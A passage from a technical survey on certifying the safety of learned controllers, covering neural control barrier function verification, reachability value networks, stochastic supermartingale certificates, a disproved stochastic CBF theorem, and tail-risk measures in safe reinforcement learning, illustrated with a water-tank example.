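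xy ≥ x₀y + y₀x − x₀y₀

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, as bound propagation requires. The inequality is linear in the unknown input u, so the best input is always at a corner of the allowed set, and the tool needs to try only the corners.

### Sizes and run times

Vertovec and colleagues cut the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and compute bounds for each piece. If the bounds prove that the certificate's conditions hold on a piece, that piece needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, the certificate is invalid. Otherwise, the method splits the piece along its longest edge. The table compares this method with dReal on the same trained networks, with one test system per row.

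| Neurons per hidden layer | Pieces examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster, running on an old consumer graphics card. The networks are still tiny by the standards of machine learning. In the last row, a network with two layers of 64 neurons took 15 times as long as the largest network, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to how long verification takes. Most of the splitting happened where h or the CBF inequality was close to zero. One of the tested systems, a cart that balances a pole, has four state variables.

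Checking a certificate with a solver requires trusting the solver. *LLM2Cert*, which uses a language model to propose the certificate, therefore aims for a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program can check.

### Lipschitz grids and certificates made of triangles

Checking an inequality at a finite set of samples can prove it everywhere if a Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the quantity involved changes between them. Suppose the quantity must be non-negative, changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and is at least 0.1 at every sample. It is then non-negative within 0.01 of each sample. Covering a unit square this way takes about 5,000 samples, and covering a six-dimensional unit cube takes about 3.5 trillion. A larger margin or a smaller Lipschitz constant reduces the number of samples, but that number still grows exponentially with dimension.

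Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, use this idea during training, so that no separate verification is necessary. They sample states together with the next state that each tried input leads to, and join the sampled states into triangles. Their certificate W has a value at each corner and is linear in between, which makes it equivalent to a ReLU network. Its sign is the opposite of h, so W ≤ 0 means safe. At every corner x of a triangle, at least one sampled next state x⁺ must satisfy

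W(x⁺) − γW(x) + bLc < 0

where γ ≥ 0 may differ from triangle to triangle. If W(x) is at most zero, the inequality forces W(x⁺) below zero, so the system stays in the safe set. The term bLc extends this conclusion from the corners to the interior: b limits the slope of W, L is the Lipschitz constant of the system, and c is the largest distance between corners, counting differences in both state and input. With b = 1, L = 2 and c = 0.05, for example, the inequality must hold with 0.1 to spare.

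These inequalities are hard constraints in an optimisation problem rather than penalties in a loss, so any solution is a valid certificate. The problem is not convex, so Strong and colleagues solve a series of convex approximations that leads to a local optimum. The resulting set is still safe but may be smaller than it could be. The method requires a true upper bound on L, which is hard to obtain from data alone, and they demonstrated it only on systems with two state variables.

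### Learning the value function instead

Training can also aim at the value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Reachability Barrier Networks, which Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, introduced, approximate the control barrier-value function with its growing weight e^{γt}. The loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the variational inequality at sampled states and times. The approximation has the form

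V(x, t, γ) = ℓ(x) + (T − t) · N(x, t, γ)

where N is the network and T the final time. At t = T the second term vanishes, so V equals the margin ℓ there without any training. The network uses sine functions in place of ReLUs, which makes N smooth, and it takes γ as an input, so an engineer can make the filter more or less cautious after training.

For a simplified car with three state variables, Kim and colleagues compared the learned sets with sets computed on a fine grid. The overlap was 97% to 98% of the two sets' combined area, and most of the disagreement was in states that the network had wrongly included. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. They then spent about seven hours training a network for three such cars that must avoid each other. That system has nine state variables, which is too many for grid methods.

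In 0.8% to 2.2% of simulated runs with a safety filter, a collision occurred even though the network had classified the start as safe. For an earlier kind of neural CBF, the rate was 28% to 31%. Kim and colleagues then subtracted a constant from V, which they chose by conformal prediction from three million simulated runs. With this correction, no start classified as safe led to a collision, but the network wrongly rejected 7% to 16% of starts. The guarantee is statistical and doesn't cover every state.

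Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, guarantee that a system can safely reach a target from every state in a set. They learn the value function by reinforcement learning, with one network choosing controls and another choosing disturbances. The function discounts the future, but this does not flatten it to zero because the task ends when the system reaches the target. After training, they certify part of the learned set using either the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics or a series of convex programs. In hardware tests, a drone controlled by their policy, which was modelled with 12 state variables, overtook another drone. The method can certify the neighbourhood of the current state during flight, which avoids covering all 12 dimensions in advance.

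Another approach ensures that no state inside a detected obstacle can count as safe, however inaccurate the learned network is. The value function never exceeds the present margin ℓ, so in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) computes ℓ directly from the obstacles the robot has detected and trains a network only for the amount to subtract, which the design keeps non-negative. But if the network subtracts too little, a state from which the robot can no longer stop in time still counts as safe, as with the car's faulty ĥ. Derajić trained such functions for systems with up to 13 state variables and calls them barrier candidates.

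### Repairing a certificate during operation

A faulty certificate h can be a good starting point for a valid one. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) repairs h by repeatedly updating it on a grid. Wherever h would fall under the worst disturbance even with the best input, the update lowers h by the rate of fall times a small time step. It leaves h unchanged elsewhere. Once h stops changing, at every state some input can keep h from falling under the worst disturbance, so the safe set is invariant.

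The update lowers the car's ĥ = 1 − p − 0.45v² at every positive speed. From a starting state (p, v), the value converges to the smallest ĥ along the best braking manoeuvre, which the car reaches when it stops. Its position has then grown by v²/2 and its speed is zero, so the limit is 1 − p − v²/2, the correct barrier function.

This form of the update can only shrink the safe set, which is a disadvantage if the original was too small. Tonkens and colleagues also use an update based on the variational inequality, which can raise h as far as ℓ. A faster method, HJ-Patch, updates only the regions that need it. In experiments, they adapted the certificate while ground robots and a quadcopter were moving, after a new obstacle appeared or wind set in. The method can ensure that each update improves safety, but the full guarantee requires convergence. Like other grid-based methods, it is also limited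 in the size of system it can handle.

### Putting the constraint into the network

The safety filters described so far correct the actions of a controller that was trained without them, so the filter and the controller can conflict, as when a filter with γ = 0.2 kept the tank nearly empty. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, make the correction the last layer of the network and train the whole network with that layer included.

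In each state, the CBF inequality and the input limits are linear constraints on the input u. If the network's raw output satisfies them all, the layer passes it on. Otherwise the layer computes candidates by moving the output onto the boundary of each single constraint and of each largest possible combination of constraints. It discards candidates that violate any other constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. An earlier version used combinations of every size, which for 12 constraints and 6 inputs gives 2,509 candidates instead of 936. A second trained output shifts the candidates along the boundary, so that the layer can return a point other than the nearest one.

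Zhao and colleagues also let a network choose γ separately for each state. In a simulation of a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, their controllers satisfied every constraint and stayed closer to the desired commands than a conventional filter with a fixed γ. An ordinary network with a penalty for violations still violated some constraints. Their controllers' output can jump from one candidate to another, which the usual proof of invariance does not allow, so they proved a version that covers such jumps. The layer enforces a CBF but does not find one, so the proof assumes that a valid CBF is supplied. It also assumes that at least one input satisfies all constraints in every state.

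### Unsafe sets learned from images

All these methods need a formula for the unsafe set. The formula for a collision uses a distance, but it is hard to write down which positions of a robot's gripper will make a bag spill its contents. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns the unsafe set from observations. A world model, a neural network trained to predict what the robot will observe next, compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state. A classifier trained on labelled examples marks some latent states as failures, and its output replaces the margin ℓ. Reinforcement learning then approximates the safety value function on trajectories that the world model generates, and a filter uses this function to override unsafe commands.

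In simulation, this filter did about as well as one with access to the true state. On a real robot it prevented spills, both when a learned policy was in control and when a person was steering. These results are the only evidence that the filter is safe, since Nakamura and colleagues leave theoretical and statistical assurances to future work. Any guarantee would require the learned world model to predict the consequences of each action correctly, the learned classifier to recognise every failure, and the learned value function to satisfy its inequality at every latent state. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN could in principle check the inequality, but a proof about latent states would not cover a spill that the classifier fails to recognise.

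### When the certificate is slightly wrong

How much an error in a learned safety certificate matters depends on whether the engineer uses the certificate to show that a finished policy is safe, to filter the policy's actions, or as a constraint inside the network.

When a policy is being certified, the certificate is used only in the proof. The verifier checks whether the learned function satisfies the required inequalities and does not compare it with the exact value function. A car certificate with the coefficient 0.55 therefore passes and gives a full guarantee, while one with 0.45 fails and gives none. The policy behaves the same after a failed check and may well be safe, but the engineer needs another certificate to prove it.

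A filter uses the certificate at every moment, so an error in the certificate can cause an accident. Suppose an engineer skips verification and installs the faulty ĥ in a car that approaches the wall at v = 1. With γ = 10, the filter first brakes at p = 0.45. By p = 0.68 it requires more than full braking, and the car hits the wall at a speed of about 0.23 even if it brakes fully from there. With γ = 2, the filter starts braking at p = 0.05 and never needs more than 80% of the available force. The car stays clear of the wall because it never enters the strip where ĥ is wrong. But γ = 2 protects only cars that start far enough away. A car that starts at p = 0.54 and v = 1 crashes for any γ, even though ĥ is positive there.

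A constrained output layer depends on the certificate in the same way. Near the faulty edge, no input satisfies all the layer's constraints. Training may make this worse, because a network that sets its own γ will tend to learn large values wherever early braking reduces performance, and in this example large values lead to the crash.

If the error has a known limit, a safety margin can compensate for it. For speeds up to 1, ĥ exceeds the correct h by at most 0.05, so after subtracting 0.05 from ĥ, every state that still counts as safe is safe. This does not change ĥ's slope, so the CBF inequality still fails along the new edge, and the filter still needs a fallback for states where it finds no valid input. Full braking works here because the margin leaves just enough room to stop.

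In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) work out this kind of correction for certificates that rate a state and an input together, which lets the filter run without a model of the system. When an existing safe controller guides the training and the learning error has a known bound, they tighten the limits on the state and relax the condition on the certificate by matching amounts, so that the filter always finds an input and the system stays within the original limits. They also train such certificates by reinforcement learning, without a safe controller to learn from. An exact solution of the equation this training tries to solve would be a valid certificate as long as it rated at least one state as safe. But the error of an approximate solution may have no bound, so this version has no formal guarantee.

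## The probability of entering an unsafe state

The certificates described so far rule out failure under every disturbance within a bound. No controller can be certified this way in the random version of the water tank, because the disturbance w is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 0.115, and therefore unbounded. An engineer can still ask how likely a failure is.

The failure probability over N steps is the probability that the state enters the unsafe set F at least once:

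p_N(x_0) = Pr(x_k is in F for some k from 0 to N)

This probability depends on the controller and the starting state, and it never decreases as N grows. Its limit is the infinite-horizon failure probability, the chance that the system ever fails. For controllers A and B the limit is 1. At every step the noise has some chance of carrying the level past the overflow mark, and that chance does not shrink toward zero, because both controllers keep pulling the level back to its usual range. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that a system under Gaussian disturbances will likewise almost surely leave any bounded safe set eventually. The first overflow takes more than four billion steps on average under A, or some 140 years at one step per second, and about 25 steps under B. The infinite-horizon probability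 does not reflect this difference, so engineers usually state a finite horizon for such systems.

### Risk per step and risk per run

Many planning methods instead limit the risk at each step. A per-step chance constraint requires Pr(x_k is in F) ≤ δ for every k. This is easier to enforce because each constraint involves only one time step, but it limits the risk over the whole run much less tightly. If the system has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

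Without independence, the overall probability of an overflow could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if one run in a thousand starts with a stuck valve and overflows at every step while the others never overflow, and 100% if every run overflows exactly once, at a random time. To guarantee at most 1% over 1,000 steps however the steps depend on each other, an engineer has to divide that 1% among them and set δ to 0.001%.

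Once the tank's level has settled under B, it is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.133. The overflow mark is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the tank overflows about 6.7% of the time. Over 50 steps from level 0, the chance of at least one overflow is about 90%. Fifty independent steps at 6.7% would give 97%, but successive levels are correlated, so high levels under B come in clusters. Under A, the settled level has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.192, so the overflow mark is more than six standard deviations above the mean. The chance of at least one overflow in 50 steps is then about one in 100 million.

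### The exact recursion

Simple Gaussian formulas like these are not available for a neural network controller. The general method works backward in time, like the recursion for the safety value function, but averages over disturbances where that one took the worst. Let v_n(x) be the probability of failing within n steps from x. Then v_0(x) is 1 in F and 0 elsewhere, and

v_n(x) = 1 if x is in F, and otherwise v_n(x) = E[v_{n−1}(f(x, π(x), w))]

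where E is the average over w. From a safe state, failing within n steps means moving to some next state and failing within n − 1 steps from there. Under B, for example, the level after a start at 1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.115, so v_1(1) is about 4%. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, use this recursion as the exact standard against which they judge approximations.

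Like the worst-case recursion, the recursion for this probability needs a grid that becomes too large beyond about six state variables, and each update also requires an average over many possible next states. Small probabilities are also hard to verify, because showing that a failure has a probability of one in 100 million requires the total error from the grid to be smaller than that.

### Supermartingale certificates

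A safety claim needs only an upper bound on the failure probability, and a barrier certificate adapted to random systems can supply one. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
- E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) in every safe state

The third property makes B a supermartingale along the trajectory until the first failure, meaning that its next value is, on average, no larger than its present one. The probability that the system ever fails is then at most B(x_0).

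The proof freezes the state at the moment it enters F. The expected value of B after N steps is then still at most B(x_0). B is at least 1 in runs that have failed and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of having failed. That probability is therefore at most B(x_0) for every N, and so over an infinite horizon too. This result is known as Ville's inequality. For example, a gambler who starts with £10, never borrows and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 10% chance of ever holding £100.

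For example, the rule u = −0.2 slowly drains the tank. The function B(x) = e^{30(x − 1.2)} equals 1 at the overflow mark. Draining multiplies B by e^{−6} at each step, and averaging over the Gaussian noise multiplies it by e^{6}, so its expected value stays constant. From level 0, the probability that the tank ever overflows is therefore at most e^{−36}, or about 2 in 10^16. This bound covers all time because the level keeps drifting away from the mark. If running dry also counted as a failure, the safe set would be bounded and no such certificate could exist.

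In *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025) credit this kind of certificate to Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas, who extended barrier certificates from deterministic to random systems in the 2000s. Chen and colleagues trace the finite-horizon version further back, to Harold Kushner's 1967 book on stochastic stability.

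### Allowing a small rise at each step

For controller A, failure is certain eventually, so any B with the three properties must be at least 1 at the start and proves nothing. Kushner's version allows the expected value to rise by a constant c at each step:

E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) + c

By the same argument, the failure probability over N steps is at most B(x_0) + cN. Functions of this kind are called c-martingales.

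A natural choice for A is B(x) = (x/1.2)². One step turns x into 0.8x + w, so the expected value of B becomes 0.64B(x) plus the variance of the noise divided by 1.44:

E[B(0.8x + w)] = 0.64B(x) + 0.0093

The rise is largest at x = 0, which gives c = 0.0093. Over 50 steps from level 0, the bound is 50 × 0.0093, or about 0.46. The true probability is about one in 100 million.

Part of the gap comes from the constant c. The bound adds 0.0093 at every step and ignores the factor of 0.64, which keeps the expected value of B below 0.026 at every step. That 0.026 limits the probability of being unsafe at any one step, but not the probability of entering an unsafe state at some point in the run. For example, a run that overflows at step 10 and recovers by step 50 has entered an unsafe state, but its B is small at the end.

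Chen and colleagues describe a standard refinement that recovers a little of this. Since 0.64B + c is at most (1 − c)B + c, the expected value of 1 − B after one step is at least 1 − c times its current value. The probability of staying safe for N steps is therefore at least (1 − B(x_0))(1 − c)^N. For A, this lowers the upper bound on the probability of failure from 0.46 to 0.37.

The bound is loose mostly because B grows only as the square of the level, while Gaussian probabilities fall extremely fast. B therefore gives ordinary levels far too much weight. The alternative B(x) = e^{12(x² − 1.44)} also equals 1 at the overflow mark but is only about 0.00000003 at level 0. Its expected value rises by at most 0.00000002 in one step, so the bound over 50 steps is just under one in a million.

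| Calculation for controller A over 50 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Square, with c added at each step | at most 0.46 |
| Square, with the factor 1 − c | at most 0.37 |
| Exponential, with c added at each step | at most 0.000001 |
| True value | about 0.00000001 |

In principle the looseness can vanish altogether. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, point out that the true probability of ever leaving a region is itself a valid certificate for staying there. They illustrate this with a gambler who wins £1 with probability 0.51 and loses £1 with probability 0.49, and who stops when ruined. Starting from £10, the chance of ever reaching £50 is

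(1 − (49/51)^10) / (1 − (49/51)^50)

or about 38%. As a function of the gambler's present wealth, this formula satisfies all three conditions, and its bound is exact. A loose bound is therefore the fault of the function someone chose, or of the family of functions a program searched.

### Searching for tighter certificates

Programs usually search among polynomials of a fixed degree, using sums of squares to prove the inequalities. A simple system in the paper by Oumer and colleagues shows how poorly this can work. The state starts between 2 and 2.3 and halves at each step, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The unsafe states lie between 1.6 and 1.9. Before noise, the first step takes the state to at most 1.15, which is nine standard deviations below the unsafe interval, so the system is almost perfectly safe.

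With the best polynomial of degree 3, the proven safety probability was only 0.006. It rose to 0.108 with degree 6 and 0.389 with degree 10. Low-degree polynomials do poorly because the ideal certificate drops from close to 1 on the unsafe interval to close to 0 just beside it, and they cannot change that quickly.

Oumer and colleagues use several functions instead of one. In their simplest scheme, B_0 applies at the start, B_1 after one step and so on, and only the last function has to be a supermartingale. Each earlier function only has to limit the expected value of the next one. They also let the last function rise slightly on single steps as long as it does not rise in expectation over k steps, which is called k-induction. With three cubic polynomials combined in this way, they proved a safety probability of 0.395, slightly better than with the single polynomial of degree 10. This is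 still far from the true probability, but cubic polynomials are much easier to search.

Chen and colleagues start from the recursion instead. They consider functions that satisfy

E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x)/α + β

in safe states, for constants α and β. With α = 1 this is the c-martingale condition, and α > 1 rewards functions that shrink on average. For the bound to be valid, it has to stay above 1 in unsafe states at every stage of the recursion, because the recursion sets the failure probability there to 1. Older methods ensured this by restricting α and β, even where B itself was far above 1. Chen and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the actual bound at the first and last stages, because it moves steadily in one direction between them.

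They tested this on a number that is multiplied at each step by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. It starts at −0.9 and must stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. The exact failure probability is 0.232. Their best bound was 0.5891, against 0.5903 for the older condition, so the improvement was negligible when α was well chosen. But with α = 1.01, the older bound worsened to 0.74 while theirs stayed at 0.59. In a second test, a random walk of 20 steps, the new bounds were no better than existing ones. The lowest bound was 0.19, compared with a true probability of about 0.04.

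*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions that bound the probability of staying safe from above, and so bound the failure probability from below. Together with an upper bound on the failure probability, this gives an interval that contains the true value, and the interval's width limits how pessimistic the upper bound can be. Earlier conditions for such lower bounds required B to be bounded, which excluded every non-constant polynomial when the state space was infinite. The new conditions remove that requirement for discrete-time systems.

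### Neural supermartingale certificates

Other researchers train a neural network as the certificate. Đorđe Žikelić and co-workers train one together with the controller, for tasks in which the system must reach a target before it enters an unsafe state. Cao and colleagues state the condition using a nonnegative function V. A proof of success with 99% probability requires V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in unsafe states. Until the system reaches the target, V must also fall in expectation by at least a fixed ε > 0 at each step, wherever V is at most 100. By Ville's inequality, V has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If it never does, the system reaches the target, because V cannot keep falling forever.

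The fixed decrease also helps with verification. A program can check the condition on a grid of states and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between, as with the deterministic certificates. But it now has to bound the network's average output over all disturbances, not just its value at one next state. Verifying a certificate of any form can take far longer than finding it. Oumer and colleagues cite a case in which computing certificates took about two minutes, while the solver checking them hit a six-hour time limit.

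The method also assumes a region that the system cannot leave under any disturbance. No bounded region has this property under Gaussian noise, so either the noise must be bounded or the analyst must stop the process at the region's edge.

Cao and colleagues compare this condition with others for the same task. An older approach uses one function to prove that the system stays safe forever and another to prove that it reaches the target. That approach fails for a drone in Gaussian wind, which would eventually hit something if it flew forever, even if it almost always lands first. A single function whose expected value must not fall before the system reaches the target handles this case. If the drone is certain to land or crash eventually, such a function exists whenever the required probability of success is achievable.

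### A theorem that promised too much

Control barrier functions raise the same issue in continuous time. With random disturbances, the usual model is

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path that moves by a Gaussian amount with variance t over any time t. The function σ sets the strength of the noise. The expected rate of change of a function h is

Lh = ∇h·(f + gu) + ½ tr(σᵀ∇²h σ)

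The last term is there because random motion to both sides changes the average of h when h is curved.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, called h a stochastic zero control barrier function if some input achieves Lh ≥ −h wherever h is positive. This is the deterministic condition ḣ ≥ −h with the expected rate of change, Lh, in place of the actual rate, ḣ. Clark stated a theorem that a controller satisfying this condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability one. The result was attractive because it offered certainty under unbounded noise with only a linear constraint on the input, and several later papers relied on it.

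The theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. The state is Brownian motion, dx = dW, and the safe states are x ≥ 0, with h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds. But from x = 1, the state has a 32% chance of going below zero within one unit of time, and it eventually does so with probability one.

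The error was in a proof by induction. Clark picked a small level θ and split time at the moments when h crosses it. A simpler process U follows the same noise as h with a slightly worse drift while h is below θ, and stays constant while h is above θ. Clark argued, interval by interval, that U never exceeds h. Since U is a supermartingale, a standard inequality shows that a small enough θ makes U as unlikely as desired to fall far below zero. The same would then hold for h.

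But once a Brownian path touches the level θ, it crosses θ infinitely often within any interval starting at that moment, however short. The first crossing, the second and all the rest therefore happen at the same instant, so the induction can go through all of them without covering any later time.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, gave only a finite-time probability for functions of this type. Suppose Lh ≥ −kh and h never exceeds H. If we count h as zero from the first failure onwards, its expected value at time T is at least h(x_0)e^{−kT}. The probability of still being safe is then at least

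(h(x_0)/H) e^{−kT}

(Their printed exponent has the maximum of h in place of k.) Even from the safest state, with k = 1, this guarantees only a 5% probability of staying safe for three units of time. Wang and colleagues proposed the stricter condition Lh ≥ 0, which removes the decay and leaves a bound of h(x_0)/H. This is Ville's inequality again, with 1 − h/H as the certificate. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, then noticed that Clark's theorem and the results of Wang and colleagues could not both be right, and gave an example in which the state can leave the safe set.

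### What certainty would cost

Clark's paper also had a theorem about reciprocal barrier functions, such as 1/h, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Its proof used the same induction. So and colleagues could not repair that argument but proved the theorem in another way, using local time, a measure of how much a random path lingers at a level. They then rewrote the reciprocal condition in terms of h:

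Lh − s²/h ≥ −h²α(h)

where s is the strength of the noise in h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term s²/h is what Clark's original condition lacked.

For Brownian motion with a controller, the condition requires a push of almost 1/x away from the edge, where x is the distance from it. At a distance of 0.01 the push must be nearly 100, and at 0.001 nearly 1,000. No motor can deliver this all the way to the edge, so a real machine cannot be guaranteed to stay safe under this kind of noise. Without noise, bounded inputs can satisfy the reciprocal condition, as Wang and colleagues illustrate with a one-dimensional system.

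Unlimited force does not guarantee safety either. In an analysis by So and colleagues, the push divided by s² grows as a constant times h^{−p}. If p is below 1, the system still has some chance of reaching the edge, although the push becomes infinite there. If p is above 1, the system never reaches the edge. If p equals 1, it is sure to avoid the edge only when the constant is at least ½.

A controller with limited force can guarantee safety only with some probability. Nishimura and Hoshino use e^{−bh} as a supermartingale in a band next to the edge, where h is at most some μ. In one of their examples, the controller can push at a speed of 1 against noise of strength 0.1, which allows b = 200. Starting about 0.01 inside the edge, the system then has at most a 14% chance of crossing it before returning to the top of the band. They wrongly present the remaining 86% as the probability of staying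 safe for ever. The 14% applies to a single approach to the edge, much as a per-step limit applies to a single step. Their condition does not restrict motion above the band, and in their simulation the original controller always pushes towards the edge, so the system keeps coming back and must eventually fail.

### Probability compared with set size

Under Gaussian noise, every controller's reachable set is infinite, so we can't rank controllers by its size, but we can rank them by failure probability. The table lists each controller's failure probability and the width its reachable set approaches when the noise stays within 0.2.

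| Controller | Width under bounded noise | Share of time overflowing | Failure probability over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.00000002% | about 0.000001% |
| B, target 1 | 0.8 | 6.7% | about 90% |
| B, target 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.13% | about 6% |
| B, target 0 | 0.8 | almost zero | almost zero |

The three versions of B have reachable sets of the same width, but their failure probabilities range from almost zero to 90%. Failure probability can also distinguish between controllers that both pass the worst-case test. With a target of 0.8, B can never overflow under the bounded disturbance, because its highest possible level just reaches the overflow mark without exceeding it. Under Gaussian noise of the same variance, B overflows in about one run in 17, while A, which has a margin of 0.2, almost never does.

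These probabilities depend on the assumed noise distribution, and small probabilities are the most sensitive to it. If the true standard deviation of the noise is 50% larger than the engineer believes, A's failure probability over 50 steps rises from about one in 100 million to about 0.06%, tens of thousands of times as high. If the noise has the same variance but is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2, A's failure probability is zero. An engineer would need a great deal of data to tell such distributions apart, because they differ most in the rare large disturbances that cause failures. The probabilities also depend on whether the disturbances are independent. Several large disturbances in the same direction are very unlikely if they are independent, but wind can blow one way for minutes. A certificate's bound is proven for the distribution in the model, and checking whether real disturbances follow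 that distribution requires measurement.

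## Expected cost and the severity of rare failures

A failure probability ignores how severe a failure is. Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a measure that can take severity into account. The designer assigns a safety cost c ≥ 0 to each time step, and the controller must keep the expected total below a budget d:

E[c(x_0, u_0) + c(x_1, u_1) + … + c(x_T, u_T)] ≤ d

A Markov decision process with a limit on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this constraint to the fact that expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so existing algorithms and theory carry over. Many algorithms subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward and raise λ while the average cost exceeds the limit.

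### What an average can hide

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a controller that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten incurs four times the budget. Raising λ does not help, because λ responds only to the mean, which would be the same if every run had a cost of 10.

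They also measured how bad the worst runs are in practice, using controllers that five standard algorithms had trained on simulated navigation tasks. In these tasks, a robot incurs a cost at every step in which it breaks a safety rule. They ran each controller 100 times, and the ten highest-cost runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of these controllers also exceeded the budget on average, so checking the mean would have been enough to identify them as unsafe. The exception was CPO on one task, which had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in the worst tenth of runs. It also received only about a ninth of the best algorithm's reward.

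Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on navigation tasks, but the reward collapsed before the worst tenth of runs came within budget. In simulated locomotion, where exceeding a speed limit incurs the cost, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget without losing the reward, including simply training with a lower budget. They tentatively suggest that a controller can fix its worst runs only if it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful.

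### When an average bounds the probability

If a run has cost 1 when the state ever enters the unsafe set F and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the failure probability. If every step in F has cost 1, each failed run has a total cost of at least 1, so the expected cost is at least the failure probability. An expected-cost budget of 0.01 then guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%.

This bound is tight when failures are rare and brief. Over 50 steps, controller B with a target of 0.8 overflows for about 0.06 steps on average, and its failure probability is about 6%. With a target of 1, it overflows for about three steps on average, so the bound is about 3, which is not useful because a probability is never greater than 1.

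Discounting weakens the bound further. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step k by γ^k, so with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total cost. A failure within T steps then contributes at least γ^T, so the failure probability is at most d/γ^T. For T = 500 and d = 0.01, this bound is about 1.5, which is again uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on expected cost can imply a limit on failure probability if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two constraints are not equivalent. Their training method can therefore constrain the failure probability directly, estimating it from batches of runs. They used the method to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, although the practical version did not meet every assumption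 of their theory.

A limit on failure probability can also be exploited, because a controller can reduce its task cost by failing in runs it could have completed safely. In one test environment in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), failed runs of a standard controller had an average task cost of 0.96, against 16.4 for safe runs. The paper proposes optimising the task cost of safe runs only, so that low-cost failures no longer improve the objective. With this change, the average cost of failed runs rose to 6.85.

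### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Assessing severity requires a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. Let h be the safety margin, a random quantity that is negative in a failure. For the tank, h = 1.2 − x. The value at risk at level τ, written VaR_τ(h), is the largest number that h reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − τ. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_τ(h), is the average of h over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest, so Tetteh and Fleming's average of the ten most costly runs in 100 estimates CVaR at 10%.

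A non-negative CVaR limits the failure probability. No outcome in the worst fraction τ exceeds VaR, so their average cannot exceed it either:

CVaR_τ(h) ≤ VaR_τ(h)

If CVaR is at least zero, VaR is too. By the definition of VaR, h is then non-negative with probability at least 1 − τ, so the failure probability is at most τ.

For a Gaussian margin with mean μ and standard deviation σ, VaR at 5% is μ − 1.645σ and CVaR at 5% is μ − 2.063σ. The table applies these formulas to the tank once its level has settled.

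| Controller | Mean margin | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| B, target 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| B, target 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| B, target 0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

A test of the mean margin would pass all four controllers, while VaR and CVaR both reject B with a target of 1.

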